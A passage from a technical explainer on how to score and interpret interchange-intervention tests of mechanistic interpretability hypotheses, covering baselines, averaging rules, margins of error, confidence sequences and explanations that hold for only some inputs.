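| 10% | 0.89 | 0.90 | −0.09 |
| 0% | 0.91 | 1 | undefined |

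As different-answer pairs become rarer, the raw score rises and the rescaled score falls. When they make up 10 percent of the pairs, an IIA of 0.89 is lower than the score from not intervening. Reporting separate success rates for different-answer and same-answer pairs is more informative.

For the shapes task, Chang and colleagues distinguish pairs in which the source changes the variable's value from pairs in which it doesn't, and they criticise earlier work for mixing the two. If most pairs leave the variable unchanged, a method can score highly without having found the variable.

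Their binary-addition task shows how easily this happens. They pair each of the 256 possible problems with 26 sources, 8 of which differ from the base in a single input bit. The first carry is 1 only if the lowest bits of both numbers are 1. Six of the eight flips don't touch these bits, and flipping either lowest bit changes the carry only if the other is 1. On average, one flip in eight changes the carry, so an inert site would score 0.875 on these pairs. The other 18 sources are chosen to change one of the carries.

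For this task Chang and colleagues give equal weight to pairs that change a carry and pairs that don't. Changing a carry always changes the sum, so a site that has no effect on the output scores 0 on the first kind, 1 on the second and 0.5 overall. The version of their method that works with blocks of neurons scored 0.767, and their best version without learned directions scored 0.936. On a scale where 0.5 becomes 0 and 1 stays 1, these scores are 0.53 and 0.87.

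### Cause and isolation

A swap can fail by changing too little or too much, and *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) scores both kinds of failure. Its test data consists of entities such as cities, each with several attributes, such as country, continent and language. Suppose a researcher claims that certain directions in a layer carry a city's continent. Copying the values along those directions from a sentence about Tokyo into the prompt "Paris is in the continent of" should change the answer from Europe to Asia. The same swap in "People in Paris speak" should leave the answer as French.

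The cause score is the share of swaps that produce the source's value when the prompt is about the target attribute. The isolation score is the share of swaps that keep the base's value when the prompt is about another attribute, averaged over all the other attributes. Huang and colleagues take the mean of the two scores and then average over the attributes of an entity type.

An inert site has a cause score near 0 and an isolation score near 1, so its mean is about 0.5. The mean can differ slightly because two cities may share a continent and the network makes some mistakes. If a swap replaced all of the network's information about the city, the scores would be 1 and 0, and the mean would again be 0.5. An overall score of 0.6 could come from a cause score of 0.9 and an isolation score of 0.3, or from a cause score of 0.2 and an isolation score of 1. In Meta's language model Llama2-7B, Huang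 and colleagues found that swapping more dimensions generally raised the cause score and lowered the isolation score.

The best method scored 60.1 percent on cities and other entities it had not seen in training, which is about 0.20 when rescaled so that the baseline of 0.5 becomes 0 and a perfect score stays 1. Sparse autoencoders scored 48.6 percent and replacing the whole representation scored 40.5 percent, both below the 50 percent that an inert site would get. *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark for sparse autoencoders, uses the same average of cause and isolation.

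Even a correct explanation may be unable to score 1. Country determines continent, so a network that places Paris in Japan might reasonably also place it in Asia, and the isolation score counts that as an error. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that some attributes may be inseparable in the network. Five methods trained with different objectives all had trouble separating country from language and latitude from longitude.

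*MIB*, a benchmark for mechanistic interpretability (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), reuses the city data. Half of its base prompts are about the attribute being swapped and half are about another, so a site with no effect on the answer again scores about 50 percent. For the language attribute in Llama-3.1-8B, directions found with DAS scored 63 percent on average over the layers. Li and colleagues tested the same attribute in the same network, using a variant of DAS trained on cause and isolation together, and got an IIA of 14.3 percent on held-out data. The search methods differed as well as the scoring, so the choice of pairs may not fully explain the gap. Interpreting either figure requires knowing how many of the swaps should have changed the answer.

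### Common inputs, rare inputs and balanced answers

Giving all inputs equal weight, so that rare ones count as much as common ones, makes sense for testing whether the network follows a rule in every case. Sampling inputs in proportion to how often they occur is better for measuring how well the algorithm predicts the network in practice.

In the three-fact network, a swap fails if o3 is false in the source and "o1 and o2" has different values in the base and the source. The second condition holds in 3/8 of pairs. If o3 is true in 90 percent of inputs instead of half, only 0.1 × 3/8 of swaps fail, and the IIA is 0.96 (0.73 after rescaling). If o3 is true in only 10 percent, 0.9 × 3/8 of swaps fail, and the IIA is 0.66 (0.23 after rescaling). So a hypothesis scores higher when the inputs that would refute it are rare, and rescaling doesn't remove the effect here.

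Balancing the answers addresses a narrower problem, which is that the inert baseline is high when most inputs have the same answer. If 90 percent do, two random inputs agree 82 percent of the time, so the baseline is 0.82. Giving equal weight to the four combinations of base and source answers lowers it to 0.5. Balancing hardly matters for the three-fact network because its answers are already nearly balanced. Its balanced IIA is 0.82, the mean of the four scores in the first table. Balanced scores can also mislead, because they give a rare kind of pair the same weight as a common one. The rows with IIAs of 1.00 and 0.88 count equally, although the first has 9 pairs and the second has 25.

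### Pairs that separate rival explanations

Many pairs can't distinguish two hypotheses because both predict the same output. For the three-fact network, compare the hypothesis that S carries the whole answer with the correct one, that S carries only o3. Their predictions differ for exactly the 12 pairs on which the first hypothesis fails. On a test that contains only these pairs, the first hypothesis scores 0 and the second scores 1.

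A false hypothesis can win such a test by a wide margin if its rival is worse. For example, the hypothesis that S carries the whole answer is wrong, but the hypothesis that S carries "o1 and o2" is even worse. Their predictions differ on the 24 pairs where "o1 and o2" is false in the source and o3 differs between the two inputs. On those pairs, the first hypothesis is right 21 times and the second 3 times, which gives scores of 0.875 and 0.125.

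Mueller and colleagues build pairs of this kind for multiple-choice questions. Their algorithm finds the position of the correct option, then looks up its letter. For example, if the base has the letters A to D and the fourth option is correct, the answer is D. To test whether a site carries the position or the letter, they use sources that change the order of the options, the letters, or both.

| Source | Output if the site carries the position | Output if the site carries the letter |
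|---|---|---|
| Letters A to D, second option correct | B | B |
| Letters K, M, R, T, fourth option correct | D | T |
| Letters K, M, R, T, second option correct | B | M |

If the source changes only the order, both hypotheses predict the same output. If it changes only the letters, they predict different outputs, but an inert site also gives D and so could be mistaken for a site for the position. Only the third source gives different outputs for the two hypotheses and an inert site.

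Mueller and colleagues report the mean over their sets of pairs. If the three kinds of pairs have equal weight, an inert site scores 1/3 on the position hypothesis because it passes only the second kind. A site that carries the letter also scores 1/3, because it passes only the first. Reporting a separate score for each set would distinguish the two failures.

Mueller and colleagues test whether a site holds the 1 carried from the ones to the tens in two-digit addition. Half the sources are random, and about half of those change the carry. The remaining sources share the base's tens digits but have a different carry, as when the base is 17 + 75 and the source is 11 + 71. (Mueller and colleagues describe these sources as leaving the carry unchanged, but their example changes it, and they also state that these sources always require a change in the output.) A site that has no effect on the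 output should therefore score about 25 percent. On Gemma-2-2B, the five methods average between 29 and 33 percent over the layers, which Mueller and colleagues judge to be at chance. On Llama-3.1-8B, the highest average is 54 percent. They see only faint signs of a carry there and suggest that the network may not have such a variable, or may represent it non-linearly.

### Leaving out the network's mistakes

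Because a network's mistakes can lower the IIA of a correct explanation, researchers often discard inputs the network gets wrong. Mueller and colleagues drop an example if the network fails on the base or on any of the sources used with it. Chang and colleagues apply the same rule to multiple-choice questions. Huang and colleagues keep only the entities and prompts on which the network does best, leaving 800 of 3,552 cities and 90 of 150 kinds of prompt.

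The resulting score describes how the network works when it answers correctly, and it can be far from the score for all inputs. For example, Gemma-2-2B answers 79 percent of the easier science questions in MIB correctly. If its errors on the base and source inputs were independent, it would answer both correctly in 62 percent of pairs. An explanation with an IIA of 0.95 on those pairs could have an IIA anywhere from 0.59 to 0.97 on all pairs.

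A model's mistakes are often concentrated in the cases that would distinguish two explanations. Llama-3.1-8B correctly answered 82 percent of Feucht and colleagues' month questions, which had offsets of up to twelve months, and most of its errors occurred when the answer was in the next year. Discarding the questions it got wrong would leave mainly those that only require counting forward through the list of months, so a hypothesis that ignores the return from December to January would look better than it should.

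Discarding questions that a model answered incorrectly can also remove evidence for an explanation. When Feucht and colleagues copied Llama's internal state from month questions into plain addition problems, they included questions it had got wrong, such as "twenty months after October". In 63 percent of the interventions with such questions, the output showed that Llama had computed the right sum, which is 20 + 10 = 30 in this example. This suggests that Llama added correctly but failed to convert the sum into a month, which fits their explanation.

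### Averaging over variables

Most algorithms have more than one intermediate variable, so researchers also have to combine the scores for different variables. Suppose an algorithm has five variables and researchers test each of them on the same 20 pairs. Each variable fails on one pair, and it is a different pair each time. Every variable then has an IIA of 0.95, and so the mean and the minimum are both 0.95. But only 15 of the 20 pairs, or 75 percent, pass all five tests. If the five failures were all on the same pair, 95 percent would pass, and if failures were independent, about 77 percent would. In general, with scores p₁, …, pₙ, the share of pairs that pass every test lies between

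1 − [(1 − p₁) + … + (1 − pₙ)] and the smallest of the p's,

or between 0 and the smallest if the first expression is negative. For ten variables at 0.95, the lower limit is 50 percent.

Li and colleagues define IIA strictly, as the share of pairs on which every variable matches. Other researchers could average over the variables and report a higher score for the same results. The strict rule favours algorithms with few variables, since each additional variable is another chance to fail. The mean can be high even when one variable scores poorly. If one variable scores 0.5 and four score 1, the mean is 0.9, while the minimum and the strict score are both 0.5.

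The choice of rule also affects how the methods compare in the multiple-choice results of Chang and colleagues. PLOT trails the full search with DAS by 0.035 on the mean over position and letter, but by 0.106 on the minimum.

### Swapping several variables at once

None of these averages measures what happens when several variables change together. For example, suppose an algorithm outputs true if two facts P and Q are both true. A network stores P at one site and Q at another, and a separate path checks whether at least one of the two facts is true in the input. The network outputs true if both sites hold "true" and this check passes.

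Without interventions, the extra check makes no difference, because if both facts are true, at least one is. It also makes no difference when only one site changes. The network should then output true only if the other fact is true in the base input, and in that case the check passes. Both variables therefore have an IIA of 1 on all pairs. But if both facts are false in the base input and we copy "true" into both sites, the algorithm outputs true, while the check fails and the network outputs false.

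If each fact is true half the time and the two values come from separate sources, both facts have to change from false to true in 1 of 16 cases. The IIA for joint swaps is 0 in these cases and 0.94 overall. A researcher who relied on the single swaps and used the algorithm to predict the effect of such a change would always be wrong.

A joint swap is a better test when its two values come from different sources. If both come from the same source and the two sites together carry everything the answer depends on, the network and the algorithm both give that source's answer. The swap then succeeds even if the researcher has mixed up which site carries which variable.

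Testing every joint swap takes a lot of computation. With 100 inputs, there are 10,000 pairs of a base and a source for a single variable, but 10 billion combinations of a base and four sources for four variables. Geiger and colleagues could check every joint swap in the shapes network because it has only 81 inputs. Mueller and colleagues and Huang and colleagues swap one variable at a time. Li and colleagues note that most of their hypotheses have a single variable, and that interactions between variables may make it harder to find large sets of inputs on which an explanation holds.

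### Averaging over layers, datasets and random seeds

A variable need not be present in every layer, so researchers often report only the site with the highest score. This is reasonable if the claim is that the network represents the variable somewhere. Averaging over all layers would lower the score of a correct explanation by including layers before the network computes the variable and after it has used it. For example, if a site scores 1 in 8 of 32 layers and the baseline of 0.5 in the others, the mean is 0.625.

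The best-scoring layer can be trivial, though. The network's next token depends only on the last layer's vector at the final token, so replacing that whole vector with the one from the source input always gives the source's output. Any hypothesis that this vector carries the final answer will therefore score 1 if the network answers the source input correctly.

Mueller and colleagues report both the mean and the best layer, and the two can rank methods differently. For the answer letter in the easier science questions on Gemma-2-2B, DAS averaged 88 percent and replacing the whole vector averaged 63 percent. In the best layer, replacing the whole vector got 100 percent and DAS got 94. (The mean is itself somewhat optimistic, since it uses the best token position in each layer.)

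The best score among many sites is also partly luck unless researchers choose the site before the final test. Huang and colleagues evaluate every layer and report the highest score on the test data. Feucht and colleagues also use test IIA to choose the number of directions. Chang and colleagues choose sites and settings on separate calibration data and then run the test once. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a competition based on MIB in which entrants choose the site and submit it with their method. MIB keeps a private test set for its leaderboard, so entrants can't pick the site that does best on it.

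Scores from different datasets or tasks may also be on different scales, which makes averaging them a problem. Four of MIB's tasks for this kind of test use IIA. The fifth, which is about identifying a person in a sentence, uses the mean squared error between the logit difference the algorithm predicts and the network's. Lower is better for this score, and the results for GPT-2 small range from 2.08 to 2.82. Averaging these errors with IIAs would be meaningless. Even among the tasks that use IIA, an average would combine scores with different inert baselines, about 0.25 for addition and 0.5 for cities.

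Runs with different random seeds can score so far above or below their mean that it describes none of them. When Chang and colleagues matched variables to blocks of neurons in all 26 layers of Gemma-2-2B at once, the mean IIA for the position of the correct option was 0.43 over five seeds, with a reported spread of 0.34. Choosing a layer first, then searching within it, raised the mean to 0.76 and reduced the spread to 0.10.

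## How precisely a finite test can measure the score

The IIA of 0.81 for the three-fact network is exact because it covers all 64 swaps. A language model accepts far too many inputs to test every swap, so researchers test a sample of pairs. The IIA they report is an estimate of the average over the whole intervention distribution, and a different sample would give a different number.

### The margin of error

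If researchers draw n independent pairs, Hoeffding's inequality puts the true average within

√(ln(2/δ) / (2n))

of the measured one with probability at least 1 − δ. For 95 percent confidence, δ is 0.05, and 1,000 pairs give a margin of ±0.043. Halving the margin takes four times as many pairs.

| Independent pairs | Margin at 95% confidence | Highest plausible failure rate if no pair fails |
|---|---|---|
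| 100 | ±0.136 | 0.03 |
| 1,000 | ±0.043 | 0.003 |
| 10,000 | ±0.014 | 0.0003 |

The last column follows the rule of 3/n. If the true failure rate is p, all n pairs succeed with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. At p = 3/n this is about 5 percent, so a higher failure rate would very probably have produced at least one failure.

Hoeffding's inequality holds for any scores between 0 and 1, so it gives a wider range than necessary when nearly every swap succeeds. If 950 of 1,000 swaps succeed, the range is 0.907 to 0.993, while an exact calculation for right-or-wrong outcomes gives 0.935 to 0.963.

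Some tests are much smaller. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) looked for a site that holds the carry in problems with four-digit numbers, in two versions of a model from different stages of training. It used 1,024 pairs to learn the directions, 256 to choose among three random seeds, and 64 new pairs for the final test. The two versions had 1 and 8 successes, which are IIAs of 1.6 and 12.5 percent. The exact ranges are 0.04 to 8.4 percent and 5.5 to 23 percent, which support the paper's conclusion that neither site works reliably. A high score would have been less conclusive, because 60 successes out of 64 are compatible with any true IIA from 85 to 98 percent.

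### Pairs that share inputs

A hundred inputs form 9,900 ordered pairs of different inputs, but the pairs are not independent tests. Each input appears in 198 of them, so one unrepresentative input affects 198 results.

Pitcan's *Concentration Inequalities for U-Statistics* (2017) explains an argument by Hoeffding that bounds the error when pairs share inputs. If the 100 inputs are shuffled and split into 50 pairs with no input in common, the pairs are independent, so the margin for 50 tests applies to their score. The score over all 9,900 pairs is the average of such scores over every possible shuffle, and averaging can't make the bound worse. The guaranteed margin is therefore ±0.19, compared with ±0.014 for 10,000 independent pairs. If the bases and sources come from separate pools, the size of the smaller pool replaces 50.

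Drawing pairs at random from a fixed pool of inputs doesn't solve the problem. For a pool of 100 inputs, Pitcan's bound is 0.26 with 1,000 random pairs and 0.22 with 10,000, and it never falls below 0.21 however many pairs are drawn. For 1,000 inputs, it never falls below 0.07.

The actual error is usually smaller than the guarantee. For the three-fact network, we can calculate how much the IIA would vary if we drew the inputs at random.

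| Test | Guaranteed margin | Typical 95% margin for the three-fact network |
|---|---|---|
| 50 pairs that share no inputs | ±0.19 | ±0.11 |
| All 9,900 pairs from 100 inputs | ±0.19 | ±0.06 |
| 10,000 independent pairs | ±0.014 | ±0.008 |

Using all the pairs is worthwhile, but here it gives only about as much precision as 160 independent pairs would. To estimate the margin of error by resampling, a researcher should therefore resample inputs, not pairs.

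Results can also share something other than an input. Robbani (2026), in *Readable, Faithful, Used*, studied how the language model Mistral-7B represents demographic groups, partly by copying activations from a prompt about one group into a prompt about another. Each experiment used 20 survey questions for each of 12 pairs of groups, giving 240 results. Robbani calculated significance from the 12 pairs, not the 240 results, because results from the same pair share whatever is peculiar to its two groups.

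### Reporting the best of many sites

Suppose 26 layers all have a true IIA of 0.5, and a researcher measures each one on 100 independent pairs. If the errors are independent, the highest score will typically be about 0.60, or about 0.66 with 1,000 sites instead of 26 layers. The same bias arises when researchers learn an alignment, because the search tends to select directions that happen to fit the training pairs.

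The simplest remedy is to choose the site on some inputs and score it on others. The scoring inputs must be new, because new pairs of old inputs share the chance features that affected the choice of site. *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (2026) chooses the best layer and position on one set of items and scores it on the rest, repeating this over 200 splits. The result therefore depends less on any one split, but the splits reuse the same items, so they aren't 200 independent experiments.

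Researchers can instead widen the margin to allow for the number of candidates. The Bonferroni correction divides δ by the number of candidates K, so that all K intervals hold at once with 95 percent confidence. With 1,000 independent pairs per site, the margin grows from ±0.043 to ±0.059 for 26 sites and ±0.073 for 1,000 sites. The correction requires a list of candidates that doesn't depend on the data. Learned directions come from a continuous range of possibilities, so researchers need new inputs to test them.

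Robbani's study shows how large the bias can be. It compares 1,089 sites by how well the distances between groups inside the network correlate with the distances between the groups' real survey answers. For groups defined by race and religion, the best attention head had a correlation of 0.45, which fell to between 0.21 and 0.32 when Robbani chose the head on part of the data and scored it on the rest. For age and political party, it fell from 0.74 to between 0.59 and 0.63.

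Robbani also shuffled the group labels many times and recorded the highest correlation among 1,024 heads each time. The 95th percentile of these maxima was between 0.34 and 0.46, depending on the type of group. All six maxima observed with the real labels were higher, so selecting the best head inflated the correlations but did not fully account for them.

A margin of error for one site also doesn't show whether a new search would find the same site. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, reran whole circuit searches on 100 resampled datasets and got very different circuits. They note that researchers seldom report uncertainty for circuits.

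### Certified Interventional Fidelity

Researchers often check the results while a test is running, stop when the results look good enough, or test more swaps of a kind that has failed. The margins above don't account for these practices. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) proposes a method that accounts for all three.

The method certifies an average. The researcher declares a distribution D over inputs, a distribution Π over interventions, and a score Y between 0 and 1. The target is

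θ = the mean of Y(x, i), with x drawn from D and i from Π

If Y is 1 when the network and the algorithm disagree and 0 when they agree, then 1 − θ is the IIA. Y can also measure how much of a behaviour returns when the researcher restores some components.

A 95 percent confidence interval misses the true score up to 5 percent of the time, and someone who checks it after every batch has many chances to stop when the interval is wrong. *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (Howard, Ramdas and colleagues, 2018) defines a confidence sequence as a series of intervals that are all correct at once with the stated probability, so the guarantee holds whenever the test stops.

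Asiaee's simpler construction gives the interval after n tests an error probability of δₙ = 6δ/(π²n²). These probabilities add up to δ over all n, so the chance that any interval is wrong is at most δ. After 1,000 tests the margin is ±0.095 instead of ±0.043.

*Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (2020) gives a tighter interval. For each candidate value m of the average, an imaginary gambler starts with 1 dollar and bets on whether each successive score will be above or below m. If m is the true average, the bets are fair, and the chance that the gambler ever reaches 20 dollars is at most 1 in 20. The 95 percent interval contains every m for which the gambler has not reached 20 dollars.

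Suppose a researcher wants to certify an IIA of at least 0.90 and every swap succeeds. The gambler testing a failure rate of 0.1 soon bets the maximum that Asiaee allows and gains 5 percent per test. The gambler's money passes 20 dollars at test 64, which rules out that failure rate. The 3/n rule needs only about 30 successes, but the researcher has to choose the number of tests before starting.

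**Choosing interventions adaptively.** If a researcher tests more interventions of a kind that fails, the plain average overstates the failure rate. To correct this, Asiaee draws each intervention i from Π with probability 1 − α and from a distribution the researcher chooses with probability α. Asiaee then weights each score by w = Π(i)/q(i), where q is the mixture of the two distributions.

Suppose one kind of swap makes up 1 percent of Π and always fails, while all others succeed. With α = 0.3, a researcher who concentrates on this kind draws it 30.7 percent of the time, but each failure has a weight of 0.01/0.307, or about 0.033, so the expected weighted failure rate is still 1 percent. No weight can exceed 1/(1 − α), which keeps the margin of error finite.

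The full procedure is as follows.

1. Declare D, Π, the score, δ, α and the margin to reach.
2. Before each test, choose the extra distribution, using any earlier results, and mix it with Π.
3. Draw an input from D and an intervention from the mixture, run the test, and record the score.
4. Multiply the score by its weight and update the average.
5. Calculate the new margin, and stop if it is small enough.

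In a second version, the researcher chooses a threshold and stops when the whole interval lies above it. If the budget runs out first, the result is "not certified", though the true value may still be above the threshold.

In the first version, as Asiaee writes it, the margin in step 5 depends only on n and α, so the number of tests can be predicted in advance. Setting α = 0.3 roughly doubles that number. Only the betting intervals can shrink faster when the scores vary little.

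The guarantee requires fresh, independent inputs from D, scores between 0 and 1, and a choice of distribution in step 2 that doesn't depend on the next score. The researcher may choose the interventions, including the source inputs, but not the base inputs. If the inputs come from a fixed pool of 100, the certificate covers only the average over that pool. Researchers who compare several explanations also need to correct for selection, and Asiaee recommends the Bonferroni correction.

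### What the certificates cost and establish

Asiaee tested the method on a small network that recognises handwritten digits. Each explanation was a reduced version of the network that kept some of the 512 units in one layer. Each test took two images and swapped each kept unit with probability p. The table shows how many tests it took to certify a fidelity of at least 0.90 with p = 0.1.

| Reduced network | Estimated fidelity | Tests with the simpler intervals | Tests with betting |
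|---|---|---|---|
| 256 units that vary most | 0.990 | 1,141 | 64 |
| 256 units, others merged into them | 0.984 | 1,219 | 93 |
| 256 units chosen at random | 0.954 | 3,549 | 249 |
| 64 units, others merged into them | 0.929 | not within 10,000 | 1,813 |

Where both methods succeeded at this threshold, betting needed 13 to 26 times less computation to produce a certificate. But a random half of the units also received one, so a certificate of 0.90 is weak evidence for an explanation when the test is this mild. With p = 0.5, the best fidelity of any reduced network was 0.689, well below 0.90.

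The choice of interval can determine whether a test is precise enough to rank two methods. With p = 0.5, merging units led to 0.033 fewer disagreements than choosing them at random. The simpler margin of ±0.067 is too wide to show which method is better, but the betting margin of ±0.016 is narrow enough to show that merging is. Asiaee ran both reduced networks on the same swaps, so that chance in which swaps were drawn affects both alike.

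Asiaee measured how well circuits of 3 to 13 attention heads in GPT-2 small restore the model's ability to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The circuits' average recovery ranged from 0.959 to 0.972. After 2,000 tests, the margins were about ±0.070 with the simpler intervals and ±0.005 with betting. With betting, 102 tests were enough to certify that the 13-head circuit's recovery was at least 0.90, and 357 were enough for 0.95. Even the betting margins are too wide to separate the circuits with 9, 11 and 13 heads, which differ by at most 0.002.

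To test the guarantee, Asiaee ran 500 evaluations, checking the interval after every 10 samples and stopping as soon as it excluded a chosen value. The 95 percent betting intervals contained the true value in 96.6 percent of the evaluations.

Adaptive sampling did not reduce the number of tests overall. Asiaee presents it as useful for finding failures, but to show that a fidelity of about 0.55 was below 0.70, ordinary sampling needed a median of 88 tests and the best adaptive method needed 118. To certify that a fidelity of about 0.92 was at least 0.90, the medians were 1,217 and 1,708. Each method was run five times, so the first difference could easily be due to chance.

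### Which earlier conclusions change

Exhaustive tests have no sampling error, so the verdicts on the shapes network and the three-fact network stand. Large gaps between scores are also fairly safe. If Wu and colleagues had tested each of their algorithms for Alpaca on 1,000 independent pairs, the gap between 0.86 for the two-boundary algorithm and 0.72 for the better rejected algorithm would exceed the two margins of error combined. The gap between 0.90 and 0.86 would not, but they accepted both of those algorithms.

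Rankings of methods are less certain. Chang and colleagues reported 0.861 for PLOT and 0.896 for the full search on multiple-choice questions. With a separate Hoeffding interval for each method, it would take about 6,000 independent pairs per method to tell these scores apart. Testing both methods on the same pairs could take far fewer, perhaps 150 if the methods disagreed on only 5 percent of pairs.

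On the simpler multiple-choice task of Mueller and colleagues, the best scores across the layers of Gemma-2-2B were 97 for DAS, 99 for a method that selects individual neurons, and 100 for swapping the whole vector. The task has 260 questions, which they divide among training, validation and two test sets. Even 260 independent test pairs would leave a margin of error of ±8 points, so these scores don't establish a ranking of the methods.

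### Averages and worst cases

A sample can also bound some of the stricter errors. The tail error for one intervention is a probability, so researchers can estimate it by averaging zeros and ones. To bound the largest expected error over a list of interventions, they can sample each intervention separately and apply Bonferroni's correction. With 100 interventions and a margin of ±0.05, this takes about 1,660 tests per intervention, or 166,000 in all, compared with about 740 for a single overall average.

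Testing a sample of swaps can't establish the worst case, because untested swaps may still fail. If 10,000 independent swaps all succeed, the failure rate is probably below 0.0003, but that still allows nearly 300,000 failures among a billion possible swaps. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) found that circuits with a low average error can still have large errors on individual inputs. They consider most of these extreme scores harmless products of how researchers define the error.

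Bounding the worst-case error from a sample requires an assumption about the untested swaps. Suppose the error never changes by more than 2 for each unit of distance between activations, and every possible activation lies within 0.01 of a tested one. Then the worst-case error is at most 0.02 above the largest error found in testing. This doesn't help with right-or-wrong scores, which can jump from 0 to 1 after a tiny change in the activation.

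Formal verification can prove such limits, but only within a chosen region. These limits are useful because researchers usually check sparse autoencoders and similar tools on unaltered text. Ladner and Althoff found that changes to the input that barely affected its meaning could change the dominant features in all five model families they tested.

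## Explanations that hold for only some inputs

In the three-fact network, the hypothesis that site S carries the whole answer has an IIA of 0.81, but its failures follow a pattern. If the base and the source agree on "o1 and o2", which two random inputs do with probability 10/16, the swap always succeeds. If they disagree, it succeeds half the time, so

IIA = 10/16 + ½ × 6/16 = 10/16 + 3/16 ≈ 0.81

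The hypothesis is exact on six of the eight inputs, which is a more precise claim than "81 percent accurate everywhere". On these six, "o1 and o2" is false, so the right answer is o3, which S carries. All 36 swaps among them succeed. The hypothesis fails only when a swap combines one of them with one of the other two inputs.

The explained share is the fraction of inputs for which a researcher claims the explanation holds, here six of the eight inputs, or 75 percent. IIA is measured over swaps instead, and the 36 swaps among those six inputs are only 56 percent of the 64 possible swaps.

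### Graphs of interchangeable inputs

Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020), in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, treated the search for inputs on which an explanation holds as a graph problem. Each input is a point, and an edge joins two inputs if swaps between them succeed in both directions. The explanation is exact on any clique, meaning a group of inputs that are all joined to one another.

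They applied this to BERT, a language model they had fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In each example the two sentences differ in one word, such as "plants" and "flowers". The proposed algorithm works out which word is more general and reverses the verdict if the sentences contain "not". At the most promising of 36 sites, they ran about 7 million swaps, one for every ordered pair of their 2,678 examples. The largest groups they found had 98, 63, 47 and 37 members, together 9 percent of the examples. The group of 98 was far from a random sample, since it used only 13 of the 69 words that appear in the dataset as the more specific word of a pair.

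A single failed swap keeps an input out of such a group, so Li and colleagues relax the condition. They call the fraction of pairs that have an edge the group's density, and they accept a group if its density is at least 0.98. Each edge represents two successful swaps, so IIA within the group is also at least 0.98.

Finding the largest group exactly would take too long on a big graph, so the algorithm searches greedily. It discards the inputs that the network gets wrong, then builds a group from each of the ten inputs with the most edges. At each step it adds the input that leaves the group's density highest, stopping when any addition would push the density below 0.98. It keeps the largest of the ten groups, removes that group's inputs from the graph, and searches again among the rest.

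### One causal model for each group of inputs

Pîslar and colleagues keep the graph but let different inputs have different explanations. They study a GPT-2 small model that adds three numbers X, Y and Z from 1 to 10. Between layers 4 and 11, the hypotheses about partial sums fit only partly. The hypothesis that the model adds X and Y first fits best, probably because GPT-2 processes text from left to right and has no information about Z when it processes Y.

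A combined causal model contains the intermediate variables of several models and assigns each input to one of those models. In one illustration, the network adds X and Y first if X is at most 3, adds Y and Z first if X is 4, 5 or 6, and adds all three at once if X is greater than 6. For 2 + 5 + 4, the combined model computes 2 + 5 = 7 and then 7 + 4 = 11, and its variable for Y + Z stays empty. For 5 + 1 + 3, it computes 1 + 3 = 4 and then 5 + 4 = 9.

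The model that adds all three numbers at once is trivial because it specifies no intermediate steps. Pîslar and colleagues count an input as explained only if it is assigned to some other model. If every input is assigned to the trivial model, the IIA is 1 and the explained share is 0. Assigning more inputs to models with intermediate steps makes the explanation more specific and allows more swaps to contradict it.

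To assign inputs to models, the method builds a graph for each model. The edge between two inputs has weight 1 if the swaps succeed in both directions and 0.5 if only one does. A group's IIA is the average weight over all pairs of different inputs in the group. The researcher chooses a minimum IIA. For each model, the search ranks the inputs by their edges and adds them to a group in that order as long as the IIA stays above the minimum. It then assigns the largest group to its model, repeats on the remaining inputs, and assigns any left at the end to the trivial model.

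The three-fact network shows the trade-off for a single hypothesis, that S carries the whole answer.

| Minimum IIA | Largest group | Its IIA | Explained share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | The six inputs where "o1 and o2" is false | 1.00 | 75% |
| 0.90 | These six and the input where all three facts are true | 0.93 | 88% |
| 0.75 | All eight inputs | 0.79 | 100% |

A greedy search may not find these groups. If the search ranks inputs by their number of edges and the minimum IIA is 1, it first adds the four inputs where o3 is true, because they have the most edges. Adding any other input would then cause a failed swap, so the search returns four inputs instead of six. The method of Li and colleagues would find the six, because some of its starting points are inputs where o3 is false.

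For the addition task, Pîslar and colleagues examined layer 7. When they required an IIA between 0.9 and 1, combinations of models explained more inputs than any of their parts alone. At 0.8, the combinations no longer had an advantage.

Their other task has only 64 inputs. GPT-2 small has to classify a logical expression as true or false. The expression joins X and Y with "and" or "or", with an optional "not" before X, Y and the whole expression. The network could work from the inside out, or it could first push the outer "not" inwards, since "not (X and Y)" is equivalent to "(not X) or (not Y)". The table gives explained shares at layer 10.

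| What the site is supposed to carry | Minimum IIA of 1 | Minimum IIA of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| One variable for all inputs | 50% or less | 100% |
| For some inputs whether there is a "not" before X, for others the value of X after that "not" | 75% | 100% |
| For some inputs whether there is a "not" before X, for others the value of X after both that "not" and the outer one | 88% | 100% |

Combining models gains less when we count swaps instead of inputs. The scores include only swaps between inputs in the same group, because if the base and the source belong to different groups, the variable to be copied is empty in the source and the combined model makes no usable prediction. A single model that explains half the inputs covers 25 percent of all swaps. Two models that together explain 75 percent of the inputs cover 28 percent of swaps if their groups are equally large, and 31 percent if one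 explains 50 percent of the inputs and the other 25.

Pîslar and colleagues take their partial scores to mean that a layer represents different quantities for different inputs. They may be right, but a network that does the same thing on every input can also produce partial scores. In the three-fact network, S always carries o3, and the inputs fall into groups only because the hypothesis happens to agree with the truth on some of them. If the researcher proposes instead that S carries only o3, all 64 swaps succeed and the groups disappear. Before concluding that a network switches between methods, a researcher should therefore look for a single hypothesis that covers every input.

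### Using the groups to improve a hypothesis

Li and colleagues use groups in this way. In the task behind the three-fact example, GPT-2 small reads six symbols. Fact o1 is that the third and fifth symbols differ, o2 that the first and sixth differ, and o3 that the second and fourth are the same. After fine-tuning, the network was right 99.7 percent of the time. Li and colleagues began with a hypothesis that contained only the answer, and found a site in layer 7 with an IIA of about 0.78.

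The graph for this site split into two groups, one where "o1 and o2" was always false and one where it was always true. Swaps within each group mostly succeeded, but swaps between the groups often failed, so Li and colleagues made "o1 and o2" a separate variable. They located it almost perfectly at one site and less well at an earlier one, in layer 5. The graph for the earlier site also split in two, and o1 was always false in the main group, which suggested that o1 was the next missing variable. They concluded that the network computes "(o1 and o2) or o3" rather than the equivalent formula "(o1 or o3) and (o2 or o3)".

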